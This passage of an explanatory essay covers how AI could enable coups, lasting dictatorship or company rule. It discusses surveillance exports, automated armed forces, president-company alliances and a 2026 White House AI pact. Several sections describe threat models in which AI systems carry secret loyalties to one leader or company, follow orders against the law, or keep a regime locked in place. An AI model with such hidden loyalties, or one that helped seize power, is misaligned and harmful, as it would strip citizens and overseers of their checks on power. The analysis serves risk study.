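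### Who buys surveillance technology

Governments that can't develop surveillance AI can import it. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, in which 36 countries sold surveillance AI, mostly facial recognition, to 136 countries. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215. After allowing for its exports of other advanced technology, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The paper found no such difference for American exports.

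Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. Uganda's government, for example, used facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei against opponents after protests, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). These governments didn't buy more of other advanced technology from China in those years, and mature democracies didn't show the pattern.

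Elections became less fair in many of the countries that bought the software during unrest, but this doesn't prove that the software was responsible. In the Taipei Times (2024), the economists attributed both the imports and the decline in fairness to rulers seeking more control. A president planning to jail opponents may buy cameras and rig an election in the same year. The data come from company announcements and news reports, which don't show how well the systems worked.

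Democracies also buy a lot of surveillance AI. Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies averaged 18 deals each and other countries fewer than nine, probably because democracies tend to be richer. Courts and newspapers in democracies can restrain the police who use the technology, so the same purchase is less dangerous there as long as those checks last.

### When citizens have AI too

AI can also help people challenge their governments. Page describes a recent experiment with around 3,000 people in which researching political questions with AI improved their knowledge and helped them tell true claims from false ones. But ordinary internet searches helped about as much, so the experiment doesn't show that AI gives citizens a new advantage over politicians.

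In 2016, activists in Brazil launched a project whose software, Rosie, searches politicians' expense claims and publishes the suspicious ones. One person with Rosie can check more receipts than a newsroom could by hand. But Rosie works because Brazil publishes the claims and doesn't jail people for complaining about them. A similar project in China would have no published claims to check.

CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, argues that generative AI threatens dictators because they rely on a single official story, and AI can produce endless alternatives. Open-weight models make those alternatives harder to suppress. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of China's DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Someone in China would still need a powerful computer to run it and a safe way to share the answers.

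There is better evidence that phones and social media help people organise than that AI does. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies in which phones and social media supported protest movements. AI could plausibly do the same by translating appeals or teaching people how to avoid surveillance, but there is no study of AI and protest organisers comparable to the one on Chinese police. This may be partly because police purchases leave public records, whereas dissidents have reason to avoid leaving any.

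Activists have also used facial recognition against the police. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) describes developers using it to identify officers who hide their names while suppressing protests. One of them, in Portland, Oregon, checked and found that the city's ban on facial recognition didn't apply to him. In Hong Kong, Colin Cheung built a similar tool during the 2019 protests. The police arrested him after he posted a video about it, and he gave up the project.

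## Could an elected leader use AI to end democracy?

In February 1992, Hugo Chávez, then an army officer, led a coup in Venezuela that collapsed within a day, and he spent two years in prison. In 1998 he won the presidency in a free election. Over the next two decades, he and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, filled the courts with supporters, replaced the constitution and stripped an opposition-led parliament of its powers. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview by Filan, Davidson considers Venezuela the best example of an elected leader dismantling a democracy from start to finish.

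Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The paper examines how a small group could use AI to seize a state. It covers both of Chávez's methods, sudden force and the slow removal of checks from inside the government. Both have always needed the help of a great many people, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that AI could replace those people.

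### How often rich democracies fall

Coups are fairly common worldwide. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's dataset lists nearly 500 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful, but very few took place in rich democracies. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that 32 democracies had spent a combined 736 years with average incomes above Argentina's 1975 level and that none of them had fallen, by coup or otherwise, while 39 of 69 poorer democracies had.

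By a common rule of thumb, an event that has not happened in *n* years of observation could still have a yearly rate as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. Here that is 3 ÷ 736, or 0.4% a year, which is about 4% a decade for each country.

The record since then is slightly worse. In 2014 the army overthrew an elected government in Thailand, which was by then richer than Argentina had been in 1975. South Korea's president tried and failed to impose martial law in 2024. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois, which keeps its own list of coups, classifies the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 as an attempted coup.

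Elected leaders have done more damage to rich democracies than generals have. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won 53% of the vote in 2010, which gave it 68% of the seats and let it write a new constitution alone. The V-Dem Institute stopped counting Hungary as a democracy in its 2020 report. If there have been about 40 high-income democracies since 1990, Hungary is one breakdown in roughly 1,400 country-years, or 0.7% a decade for each country. Because this estimate rests on one case, it could easily be several times too low, and including slightly poorer countries such as Turkey would raise it.

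Partial declines are more common. V-Dem's 2026 report moved the United States from liberal democracy to the weaker category of electoral democracy. *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), by Nord and other V-Dem researchers, found that about half of all episodes of democratic decline since 1900 had reversed, as had nearly three-quarters of those in the last 30 years.

All these rates come from a world in which every leader needed human soldiers and officials. They are a reasonable guide to the next few years, but they could become misleading quite quickly if that changes.

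### What a coup needs from people

Soldiers mostly don't want to shoot one another. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that this makes a coup a coordination problem. Each officer wants to end up on the winning side, so his choice depends more on what he expects other officers to do than on whether he likes the government.

Suppose an officer expects 20 years in prison if he joins a coup that fails, and 5 years if he opposes one that succeeds. If the chance of success is *p*, he does better by joining when

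5 × *p* > 20 × (1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above 80%. His opinion of the president doesn't appear in the formula at all. The plotters' main task is therefore to make success look nearly certain. They might seize a radio station and announce that the army's commanders support them. Or they might call those commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone has already agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of the army could be enough, because the other soldiers have no safe way to find out how many of them still back the government.

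A government can use the same logic to save itself. In February 1981, Spanish officers held the parliament at gunpoint and sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and told the army to defend the constitution. Every wavering officer knew that the others had also heard the order, and the coup had collapsed by the next day.

Individual soldiers can also do less than their orders require. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, he sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the building and that he had not carried out the order. Within about two and a half hours of the declaration, 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law, and Yoon agreed before dawn to lift it.

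Plotters who hold the capital still need people to run the country. In March 1920, troops took Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank refused to give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp gave up within five days.

### What AI changes

*AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three features of advanced AI that could remove these obstacles. One is singular loyalty, meaning that an AI workforce answers to one leader instead of to the law. A president could openly order that all military AI obey the commander-in-chief. American soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution and must refuse clearly illegal orders, but it may currently be legal to program a machine without any such limit.

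Secret loyalties in AI systems would be less useful to a president, who can usually claim in public that government systems ought to obey him, than to someone without that authority, such as a company's leaders. They are also riskier than openly claiming obedience, because a tester might discover the loyalty years later in a stored copy of the model.

The paper also warns about exclusive access, in which a few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. It would be like having an enormous staff of gifted advisers, none of whom would leak their plans. Davidson expects AI to become good at political strategy later than at coding, because a developer can test a program immediately, while a political plan may take months to succeed or fail.

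Davidson thinks a head of state could succeed with loyal AI systems alone. The strategy would be obvious, so the leader wouldn't need brilliant AI advice. It is much less clear that exclusive access to advanced AI would be enough by itself. A president who had it would probably use it to work out how to get loyal systems into the army and the civil service.

### Automated armed forces

In Davidson's main scenario, tension with China leads the United States to rush AI into its armed forces. The president says military AI should obviously follow the commander-in-chief, since drones have never checked whether orders are legal. Critics reply that this would let him stage a coup, but he has enough supporters to get the policy adopted.

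An elected president may never need to announce a coup. When protesters next fill the streets, he could order drones to clear them, probably without shooting anyone. In June 2020, when Donald Trump wanted to use troops against protesters, his defence secretary, Mark Esper, publicly opposed this. If drones instead carry out every order, judges, officials and governors will gradually realise that nobody can stop the president, and most will start to cooperate.

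Davidson thinks the US Constitution clearly aims to limit the president's control over the armed forces. But its framers did not foresee a robot army, and he isn't confident that a court reading the text line by line would forbid one.

| What the plotters need | With human soldiers and officials | With automated ones |
|---|---|---|
| A force to act first | Officers willing to join, any of whom might talk | Control of the command system |
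| No resistance from other forces | A widespread belief that the coup will win | The same control over other machines, or machines that wait when orders conflict |
| A working state afterwards | Officials, bankers and engineers who turn up for work | AI systems, data centres and electricity |
| Obedience to unpopular orders | Soldiers who stay loyal for years | Software that nobody else can change |

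A coup could succeed with only 10% of the automated forces loyal to the president if the other 90% did nothing during the constitutional crisis. A seemingly cautious rule that military AI must stand by whenever its orders conflict could therefore help a coup.

Partly automated armies would still contain people who could refuse. But the president could send machines in first, and by the time human soldiers faced the choice Singh describes, the plot would already look likely to succeed. Automation also gives power to the people who buy the software and set its permissions. Davidson thinks they would be better placed than admirals to interfere with a plot.

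### Removing checks from the inside

An elected leader who weakens checks step by step needs officials to carry out each step. In 1972, Richard Nixon's White House gave the head of the tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of about 200 political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in a safe. If AI loyal to the president had run the tax system, it could have opened all of the investigations that day.

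Davidson argues that leaders also have to be less blatant because they need human helpers. They need an ideology or excuse that their supporters can believe, and some supporters will leave if the excuse becomes too implausible. A leader with an AI workforce could lose many of these supporters and still run the government.

Large changes to a civil service can happen fast. More than 300,000 people left the US federal civil service in 2025 through resignations, retirements and dismissals. AI did not replace most of them, so agencies had to cut services or manage with fewer staff. A future government that could replace its officials with AI could remove reluctant ones and still get their work done.

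Better AI could also help a leader compete politically. His staff could draft a hundred versions of a law and predict which would survive in court, or write a different appeal for every voter. AI would help him most if the opposition had weaker tools, which a government might arrange through licensing. The restriction the White House requested on GPT-5.6 lasted only weeks, but a president could use similar pressure to keep the best models from opponents.

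### Slow armies, courts and rival AI

Armies tend to adopt new technology slowly. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, but it reportedly delivered only hundreds. A Pentagon directive from the same year requires commanders to keep appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

This gives the United States some time, but probably less than peacetime experience suggests. Ukraine produced more than a million drones in 2024 because it was fighting for survival, and Davidson's scenario assumes similar pressure from China. A defence secretary can also rewrite a directive without asking Congress. Slow change in the military would not prevent the replacement of civil servants, which needs only software.

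Complexity may be a more durable obstacle. Davidson expects a modern army to have hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment, and doubts that anyone could easily make them all obey one hidden master. This is more reassuring about a company trying to take over in secret than about a president, who is already at the top of the official chain of command.

Courts and federalism have continued to check presidential power in recent disputes. In October 2025, Trump tried to deploy the National Guard in Chicago over the Illinois governor's objections. Lower courts blocked the deployment, the Supreme Court refused to lift the block in December, and Trump withdrew the troops. American states also run elections, and their governors command their own police. Unlike Orbán, who had to deal with only one government, a president would have to overcome dozens of separate governments.

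But courts depend on other people to enforce their rulings. The US marshals who protect judges and carry out their orders belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. When Trump complied with the Supreme Court over Chicago, soldiers and officials might well have refused to help him defy it. If a president had automated forces, state police could still make the country hard to govern by refusing to cooperate, but they could not defeat those forces.

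Filan asked why other people wouldn't use their own AI to stop a coup. Davidson replied that an opposition party can't install its software on robots that the government owns. The party's AI might give good advice but would have no legal authority to command a regiment or cancel a tax bill. Rival AI seems more useful against gradual backsliding, where much of the struggle is in courts, elections and the press. As long as several companies sell models of similar quality, a leader's opponents can have AI advisers about as good as his.

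### When the president and the company help each other

An alliance between a head of government and a leading AI company could remove several of these obstacles at once. Davidson points out that a company has exclusive access to its best AI by default, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily in its development to get the same access. But a president can deploy loyal systems openly, without having to hide their loyalty as a company would. If they work together, the company can supply the AI and the president can order the army to use it.

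The company could also offer engineers, compute and influence over what the public reads. The president could offer contracts, electricity permits, protection from lawsuits and competition cases, and export rules that hurt the company's rivals. He could also classify the work, so an employee who spoke to a journalist about it might go to prison.

A president and an AI company would normally be among the main checks on each other. Governments can investigate companies and arrest their executives, as Russia did with Khodorkovsky, and a company can refuse a government's demands, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's in February 2026. Allies have little reason to do either, because the president would lose his best source of AI by prosecuting the company, and the company would lose its protector by exposing him.

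A government and its AI supplier could come to depend on each other without any plan to end democracy. The government might sign an exclusive contract because one company's model is the best and separate systems are hard to secure. Five years later, the army, the tax office and the benefits system might all run on that model, and half the company's revenue might come from the state. Each side could then ruin the other, but that threat is a credible check on abuse of power only if one of them would rather be ruined than go along with the abuse.

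Nationalisation could produce a similar result more quickly. If the state merged the leading developers into one project, the executive would gain exclusive access to its AI, and there would be no independent companies left that might have refused the president. The companies' former leaders might stay on to run the project. A parliament could still oversee it if it had its own experts and the right to see classified work. If it had neither, a single official might decide whose orders the AI followed.

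Such alliances can break down. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024, and by June 2025 the two were threatening each other in public. A president and an AI company planning a coup would have even more to fear from each other, because the president could seize the company once his power was secure, and the company could train its AI to obey its own executives. That fear should make some potential partners hesitate. It is less likely to stop partners who come to depend on each other gradually and never have to decide whether they trust each other completely.

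### The White House commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk for xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

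The companies voluntarily agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give a team enough authority to stop models from breaking into computer systems, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of each company's own board review the results. The agreement says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Trump also planned a board of about ten people to oversee the industry and backed the rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

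Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority will receive the auditors' reports or be able to punish a company, and concludes that self-regulation has become state policy. This lack of public oversight is a serious weakness if the danger is an alliance between a company and a president. An auditor who found that a model served the company's chief executive would report it to the board, which might already know, and nothing in the agreement would require anyone to tell Congress.

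Basu (2026), in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, describes the president and the industry as partners in an enormous bet, and says neither could plausibly deny responsibility if it went wrong. This shared stake gives both a reason to play down bad news. But most governments that back a large industry have the same reason, and the president and the industry would have it even if neither wanted unchecked power.

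The phrase "mutual capture" comes from *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (Fortunato, 2026), an essay published three months before the agreement. *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* argues that the American state needs a few AI companies to keep its technological lead, while the companies need its subsidies, protection and diplomatic support. The companies also help shape the rules that govern them, and the state lacks the expertise to judge their technology on its own. Fortunato concludes that democracies have entrusted their security to firms that answer mainly to shareholders.

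The September agreement fits part of this account, since the companies agreed to rules that they will largely enforce themselves, and the president endorsed those rules. But it doesn't show that either side controls the other. It gives no company an exclusive contract, gives Trump no special access to any model, and doesn't cover whose orders military AI should follow. The people involved also didn't all take the same position. The day before the signing, Amodei brought the Senate majority leader suggestions for a law on catastrophic AI risks, according to Görgen, and after the meeting he said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

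The government's clashes with Anthropic in February and June count against the idea that the companies had captured the state, but they fit a state that punishes companies until they cooperate. Anthropic may have signed in September because it had given in, or just because it saw little harm in promising to hire an auditor.

A change at the Commerce Department may matter more than the agreement. The department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is supposed to be independent, but its staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office after being asked to, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the government's AI experts answered to the president, they would be badly placed to warn Congress about a system that served him. But informal reporting is well short of letting the White House decide what the experts conclude.

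Fortunato expects the partnership to break down if capable models become cheap and widely available, because the state would no longer depend on a few companies. Open-weight models already make AI cheaper and more widely available, though they would help less if the leading company pulled far ahead.

The companies also don't seem to be relying on one president alone. In early October, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress, despite their warm welcome at the White House. The Democrats won both houses in November.

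## Could such rule spread worldwide and last?

Spreading a regime across the world and making it last are different problems. Someone who took control of the United States would still face almost 200 other governments, and would grow old. Nazi Germany conquered most of Europe but fell after twelve years. The Kim family rules only half of the Korean peninsula, but has done so since 1948, longer than the Soviet Union existed.

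### From one country to the whole world

The first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). Whoever runs the project decides whom its AI obeys. If an intelligence explosion follows, the project could use its lead to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, sabotage rival projects and disarm other countries without bloodshed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead, one large enough for complete world domination, a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries would then have only the power the project chose to give back.

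Forethought calls this speculative and doesn't explain how the disarming would happen without bloodshed. The argument also needs the intelligence explosion to be fast, to last, and to happen without much help from outside the project.

A leading country might not need weapons at all. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that economies have recently grown at roughly steady rates. If two countries grow at the same rate, the one that is eight times larger stays eight times larger. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so larger economies might also grow faster. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output, *Y*:

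growth rate = *k* × *Y*, which gives *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

Suppose the leader produces 60 of the world's 100 units of output and initially grows at 10% a year. The other countries trade freely with one another, so they grow like a single economy of 40 units, initially at 6.7% a year.

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
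| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output in year 10, so it can only describe the years before growth runs into physical limits. The result also depends heavily on the starting shares. If the leader had begun with 40 units, the others would have outgrown it. The United States has only about a quarter of world output, though it and its allies together already have more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States alone to about 70%.

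The strongest economic objection is that technology spreads. Suppose American AI tells workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Germany then has the robots and much of the knowledge of how to make them. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. Democracies would find that hard, especially if it meant impoverishing other democracies. A small group that had already seized power at home would find it easier, so a successful coup could make worldwide rule more likely.

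A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought secrecy would be less of a problem, because it is easier to stop AI systems from leaking than a whole industry of people. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided that nobody attacked or blockaded it. But in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan thought modern communications made it highly implausible that the first country with a breakthrough in AI could keep its monopoly long enough to subjugate the others. The evidence so far favours Caplan, because open-weight models are only about three months behind the best public ones, though an intelligence explosion could make a three-month lead long enough.

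In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated competition between two economic blocs thousands of times. The runs differed in how quickly technology spread, how much AI improved through use, and how much income went back into hardware. In about a fifth of them, the gap between the blocs eventually closed. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those runs involved an intelligence explosion.

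These shares are not probabilities, because about 62% of runs had an intelligence explosion by design. Sytsma drew the number that governs self-improvement evenly from −0.30 to 0.50 and counted any positive value as an explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing when a follower can still respond. Sytsma reran the simulations that had reached a hundredfold gap, letting the follower intervene once the leader was five times richer. The strongest package of interventions, which included tight limits on the leader's chips and supply chains, prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of runs without an intelligence explosion but only 12% of runs with one.

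### Nuclear weapons, rivals and factories

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious obstacle to disarming the world by force. Russia deploys roughly 1,700 warheads on long-range missiles and at bomber bases. If an attacker destroyed or intercepted 99% of them, about 17 would still get through. Submarines are especially hard to disarm, and Britain has kept at least one armed with nuclear missiles at sea at all times since 1969. AI might help an attacker find submarines, shoot down missiles or break into command systems, but the attack would have to work the first time, and nobody could rehearse it on the real targets.

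Deterrence is much weaker against a country that outgrows its rivals economically. A Russian president might launch missiles to stop an invasion, but would be very unlikely to do so because America's share of world output had risen from 60% to 65%. There might never be a year in which the threat was bad enough to justify nuclear war.

Rivals have other ways to respond while the gap is still small. Forethought suggests they could pressure the leader to share its model by threatening war or withholding parts it needs to make chips. The Netherlands, for example, could stop ASML's sales. These threats would work less well against a coalition of governments that included the whole chip supply chain. Rivals who expected to live under somebody else's world government might also steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb data centres.

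Physical industry would slow a company down even more than a country, because a company starts with so little of it. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, at about $400 trillion. If a company with a monopoly on frontier AI acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a competitor caught up, it would have to double its capital every month to overtake everyone else in that time, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Forethought originally estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double after AGI. At that pace the company would need almost nine years, and its government would have that long to notice. In a later addition to the essay, Forethought considers faster doubling more plausible but still describes the whole scenario as unlikely.

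A country's temporary lead could become permanent if it lasted long enough for the country to reach space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, the others could copy all its technology and still never catch up. This is very speculative, partly because we don't know whether the first to arrive could keep others out.

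### How AI could preserve a regime

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case that AI could lead to lock-in, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that it would be feasible for institutions run by AGI to pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say much less about whether anyone would do this.

The rulers' goals would have to survive without distortion. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought about new situations. Rulers with AGI could instead store an AI system that had learned their views in great detail and could apply them to unforeseen cases. Keeping several copies would protect the system's data from damage. If each copy of a number has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a majority vote among three copies will be wrong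 about three times in a million, and a vote among five about once in 100 million. Spreading the copies across continents would also protect them from fires and earthquakes.

AI systems would then have to pursue those goals, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less certain about this. A system that governs for centuries has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its values. To reduce this risk, the regime could often restart its systems from a tested version, and have copies that had learned less supervise those that had learned more. For a difficult decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and compare their answers. If some argument reliably changed the systems' values, the regime could keep them away from it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

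Finally, the regime would have to keep anyone or anything from disrupting it. The argument assumes that the regime already dominates the world economically and militarily. Natural disasters would be a minor threat, because an AI system with its own power supply could survive an asteroid impact that blotted out the sun for years. Loyal AI systems would outnumber human opponents and could watch each of them constantly.

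Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that renting enough chips to match one human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, assigning a human-level AI to watch every person on Earth would cost roughly $700 trillion a year, or about six times world output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the total would be $7 trillion a year, which a much richer world could easily afford. They doubt that a dominant regime would need to watch everyone so closely. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for space.

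### Why earlier regimes fell

The same paper lists four things that have brought governments down in the past, and AI would affect each of them differently.

**Foreign intervention** ended Nazi Germany and the Aztec empire. Outsiders can also upset a regime without invading. Japan had almost given up guns during its long isolation, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. AI removes this danger only if it gives the regime control of the world, or at least a very large military lead. A regime that froze its technology to keep its values stable would be vulnerable to outsiders, as Japan was.

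**Ageing and death** force every ruler to hand over power eventually. AI systems don't age, and AI might also speed up medical research enough to keep a human ruler alive. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, because most dictators lose power in some other way first.

New technologies can threaten a regime by spreading new values, as printing spread Protestantism. AI would probably increase this threat at first by speeding up change. The threat would end only when there was little left to invent, or when the regime was so dominant that no invention could help its opponents enough to endanger it.

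AI helps a regime most directly against **internal rebellion**. With automated soldiers and officials, the regime no longer depends on insiders' loyalty, and any revolt would have to defeat the machines.

AI could therefore protect a national dictatorship from its own people while leaving it exposed to foreigners. The outside world is also very important in Caplan's history of totalitarian regimes. In his account, Hitler faced no serious internal opposition and could have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, and were very secure even while millions of their subjects starved. After them, Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people live relatively normal lives. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* attributes the end of totalitarian rule in these cases to defeat by foreign armies or new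 leaders who loosened control.

Caplan thinks the new leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by cutting itself off, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas and falls so far behind that its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. He calls this the totalitarian dilemma, and it would disappear under a totalitarian world government, or if a few totalitarian states divided the world between them as in Orwell's *1984*. People would also have nowhere to emigrate to, a danger of world government that the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* stresses.

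North Korea is a problem for the second half of the dilemma. It cut itself off and fell far behind South Korea, but its regime has survived, partly because China has protected it and it now has nuclear weapons. Deterrence can thus protect a regime from being removed by other countries, as well as prevent one from taking over the world.

Caplan thought the main threat to a totalitarian regime came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party, so he expected better surveillance of ordinary people to add little to its lifespan. He imagined brain scans that would keep such sceptics out of office. An AI that had read a candidate's private messages for thirty years might identify them nearly as well.

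Historians disagree about how much the successions reveal. Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, disputes the usual account of how Khrushchev and Deng came to power. In his book *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, he argues that the three things in the title decided those struggles, rather than the contenders' policies. If he is right, a hardliner could have won either time. Caplan himself later called Deng's rise amazingly lucky for China, in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*. But he also saw reason to expect some softening anyway, because revolutions bring fanatics to power, while established regimes attract cautious careerists, who outnumber the fanatics after about two generations. A regime could interrupt this process by storing its founder's views in an AI system and letting that system choose the officials.

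### Would company rule last as long?

More people can normally remove a company's leaders than can remove a dictator. Shareholders can replace the board, which can dismiss the chief executive, and customers can buy elsewhere. Companies also tend to be short-lived. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues found in 2015 that about half of listed American companies disappear within roughly ten years, most often because another company buys them.

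These checks depend on things that a ruling company might control. A shareholder vote matters because a court will enforce it, and a takeover requires a buyer that the company can't shut down. Customers matter only while the company needs their money. If its own machines mined, farmed and built everything its leaders wanted, it could keep operating without any customers. Forethought warns that a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them, or ignore them.

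Legal authority over a company may not be enough to control it. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees' support kept Altman in his job, but employees at another company might force a chief executive out. If AI did all the work, there would be no employees to do either, and the result would depend on whose instructions the AI followed.

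Weak legitimacy is a more lasting handicap. A government can claim to rule in the name of the nation, God or a revolution, but few people believe that a software company has any right to rule them. This matters a lot while the company needs soldiers and officials to obey it, and while a stronger state can choose whether to back the company or the public. Even the East India Company, which had its own army, depended on a charter from Parliament, and Parliament ended its rule after the rebellion of 1857.

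A company that controlled its own automated forces might find it easier to stay in power than a totalitarian state would, because successors who want to stay rich and in charge are easier to find than successors committed to remaking human nature. Caplan notes that authoritarian governments have lasted better than totalitarian ones, partly because many keep their people fairly prosperous and so have less to fear from comparison with other countries. A company that kept its subjects comfortable and mostly left them alone would benefit in the same way.

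Company rule is therefore probably the less durable of the two at first, while it still needs courts, customers and a tolerant government. If it survives that period, there is little reason to expect it to end sooner than a totalitarian government would. *Here Are The Pathways*, a list of possible routes to lock-in, includes an oligopoly of AI companies that keeps most of the income from automation without anybody directing the outcome. Company rule might therefore have no leader whose death or change of heart could end it, though competition between the companies might.

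### Drift, quarrels and mistakes

A very stable regime can still fall far short of permanence. If it has a one in 1,000 chance of collapsing each year, it has a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep the yearly risk below about one in 1.4 million. Ancient Egypt, which a reader of Caplan's summary on Econlib (2005) mentioned as a long-lived state, had a monarchy for about three thousand years, but some thirty dynasties held the throne and central rule broke down several times.

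Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that a regime needn't start with such a low risk. It could make itself secure for a few decades, use that time to become secure for a few centuries, and so on. This is plausible, but it means the best time to bring the regime down would be in its early decades, when its AI was least tested and it might still have foreign rivals.

The regime could drift because the ruler changes his mind, and AI systems that do whatever he says would follow his new wishes. To fix his present values for good, he would have to order the systems to disobey him later, and rulers don't usually like giving up power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that almost nobody might want to build an institution that they couldn't change afterwards. If the AI instead obeys whoever holds the office, Caplan's succession problem returns, and a reformer could inherit the whole system. With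 obedient AI, a reformer like Gorbachev could dismantle a dictatorship much faster than Gorbachev did, because no hardline general could stop him.

A ruling group can also turn on itself. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 join forces and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first coalition. Automation makes the problem worse in one way, because a ruler who needs only five partners gives each of them far more power than any of a thousand officers would have had. The partners could try to build a joint AI system to enforce their agreement on all of them. That might stop the quarrels, but each would have to be sure that none of the others had tampered with it.

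Dictators also make disastrous mistakes. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler declared war on the United States. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, argue that such disasters usually happen when a leader miscalculates and the country's institutions give better-informed subordinates no way to stop him. AI advisers wouldn't fear prison, so they could be more honest than human ones, unless the ruler had trained them to agree with him. A world government would also have no rival states to fight, so it could survive blunders that would have made a smaller state lose a war, just as Mao stayed in power after the famine he caused.

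But a mistake built into the system could be fatal to the regime. Majority voting among copies works when their errors are independent. If a regime runs on a million copies of one model, they all share its flaws and will vote for the same wrong answer. An attacker who found a way into one could get into the rest. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about whether anyone could bring down a dominant regime, because some attacks might cause worldwide damage only when power is centralised. The regime could protect itself by using several different models, but then it would have to make sure they all had the same goals.

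## How likely is each outcome?

No government or company has ever had AI that could replace its soldiers and staff, so there is no historical record of how often the owners of such AI would abuse it. The published probabilities are personal judgements about different events. One is the probability that a couple of dozen people control the world, while another covers any concentration of power that causes more than $100 billion in damage. A higher number may therefore mean only that the forecaster was considering a broader event.

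### Fewer than 25 people

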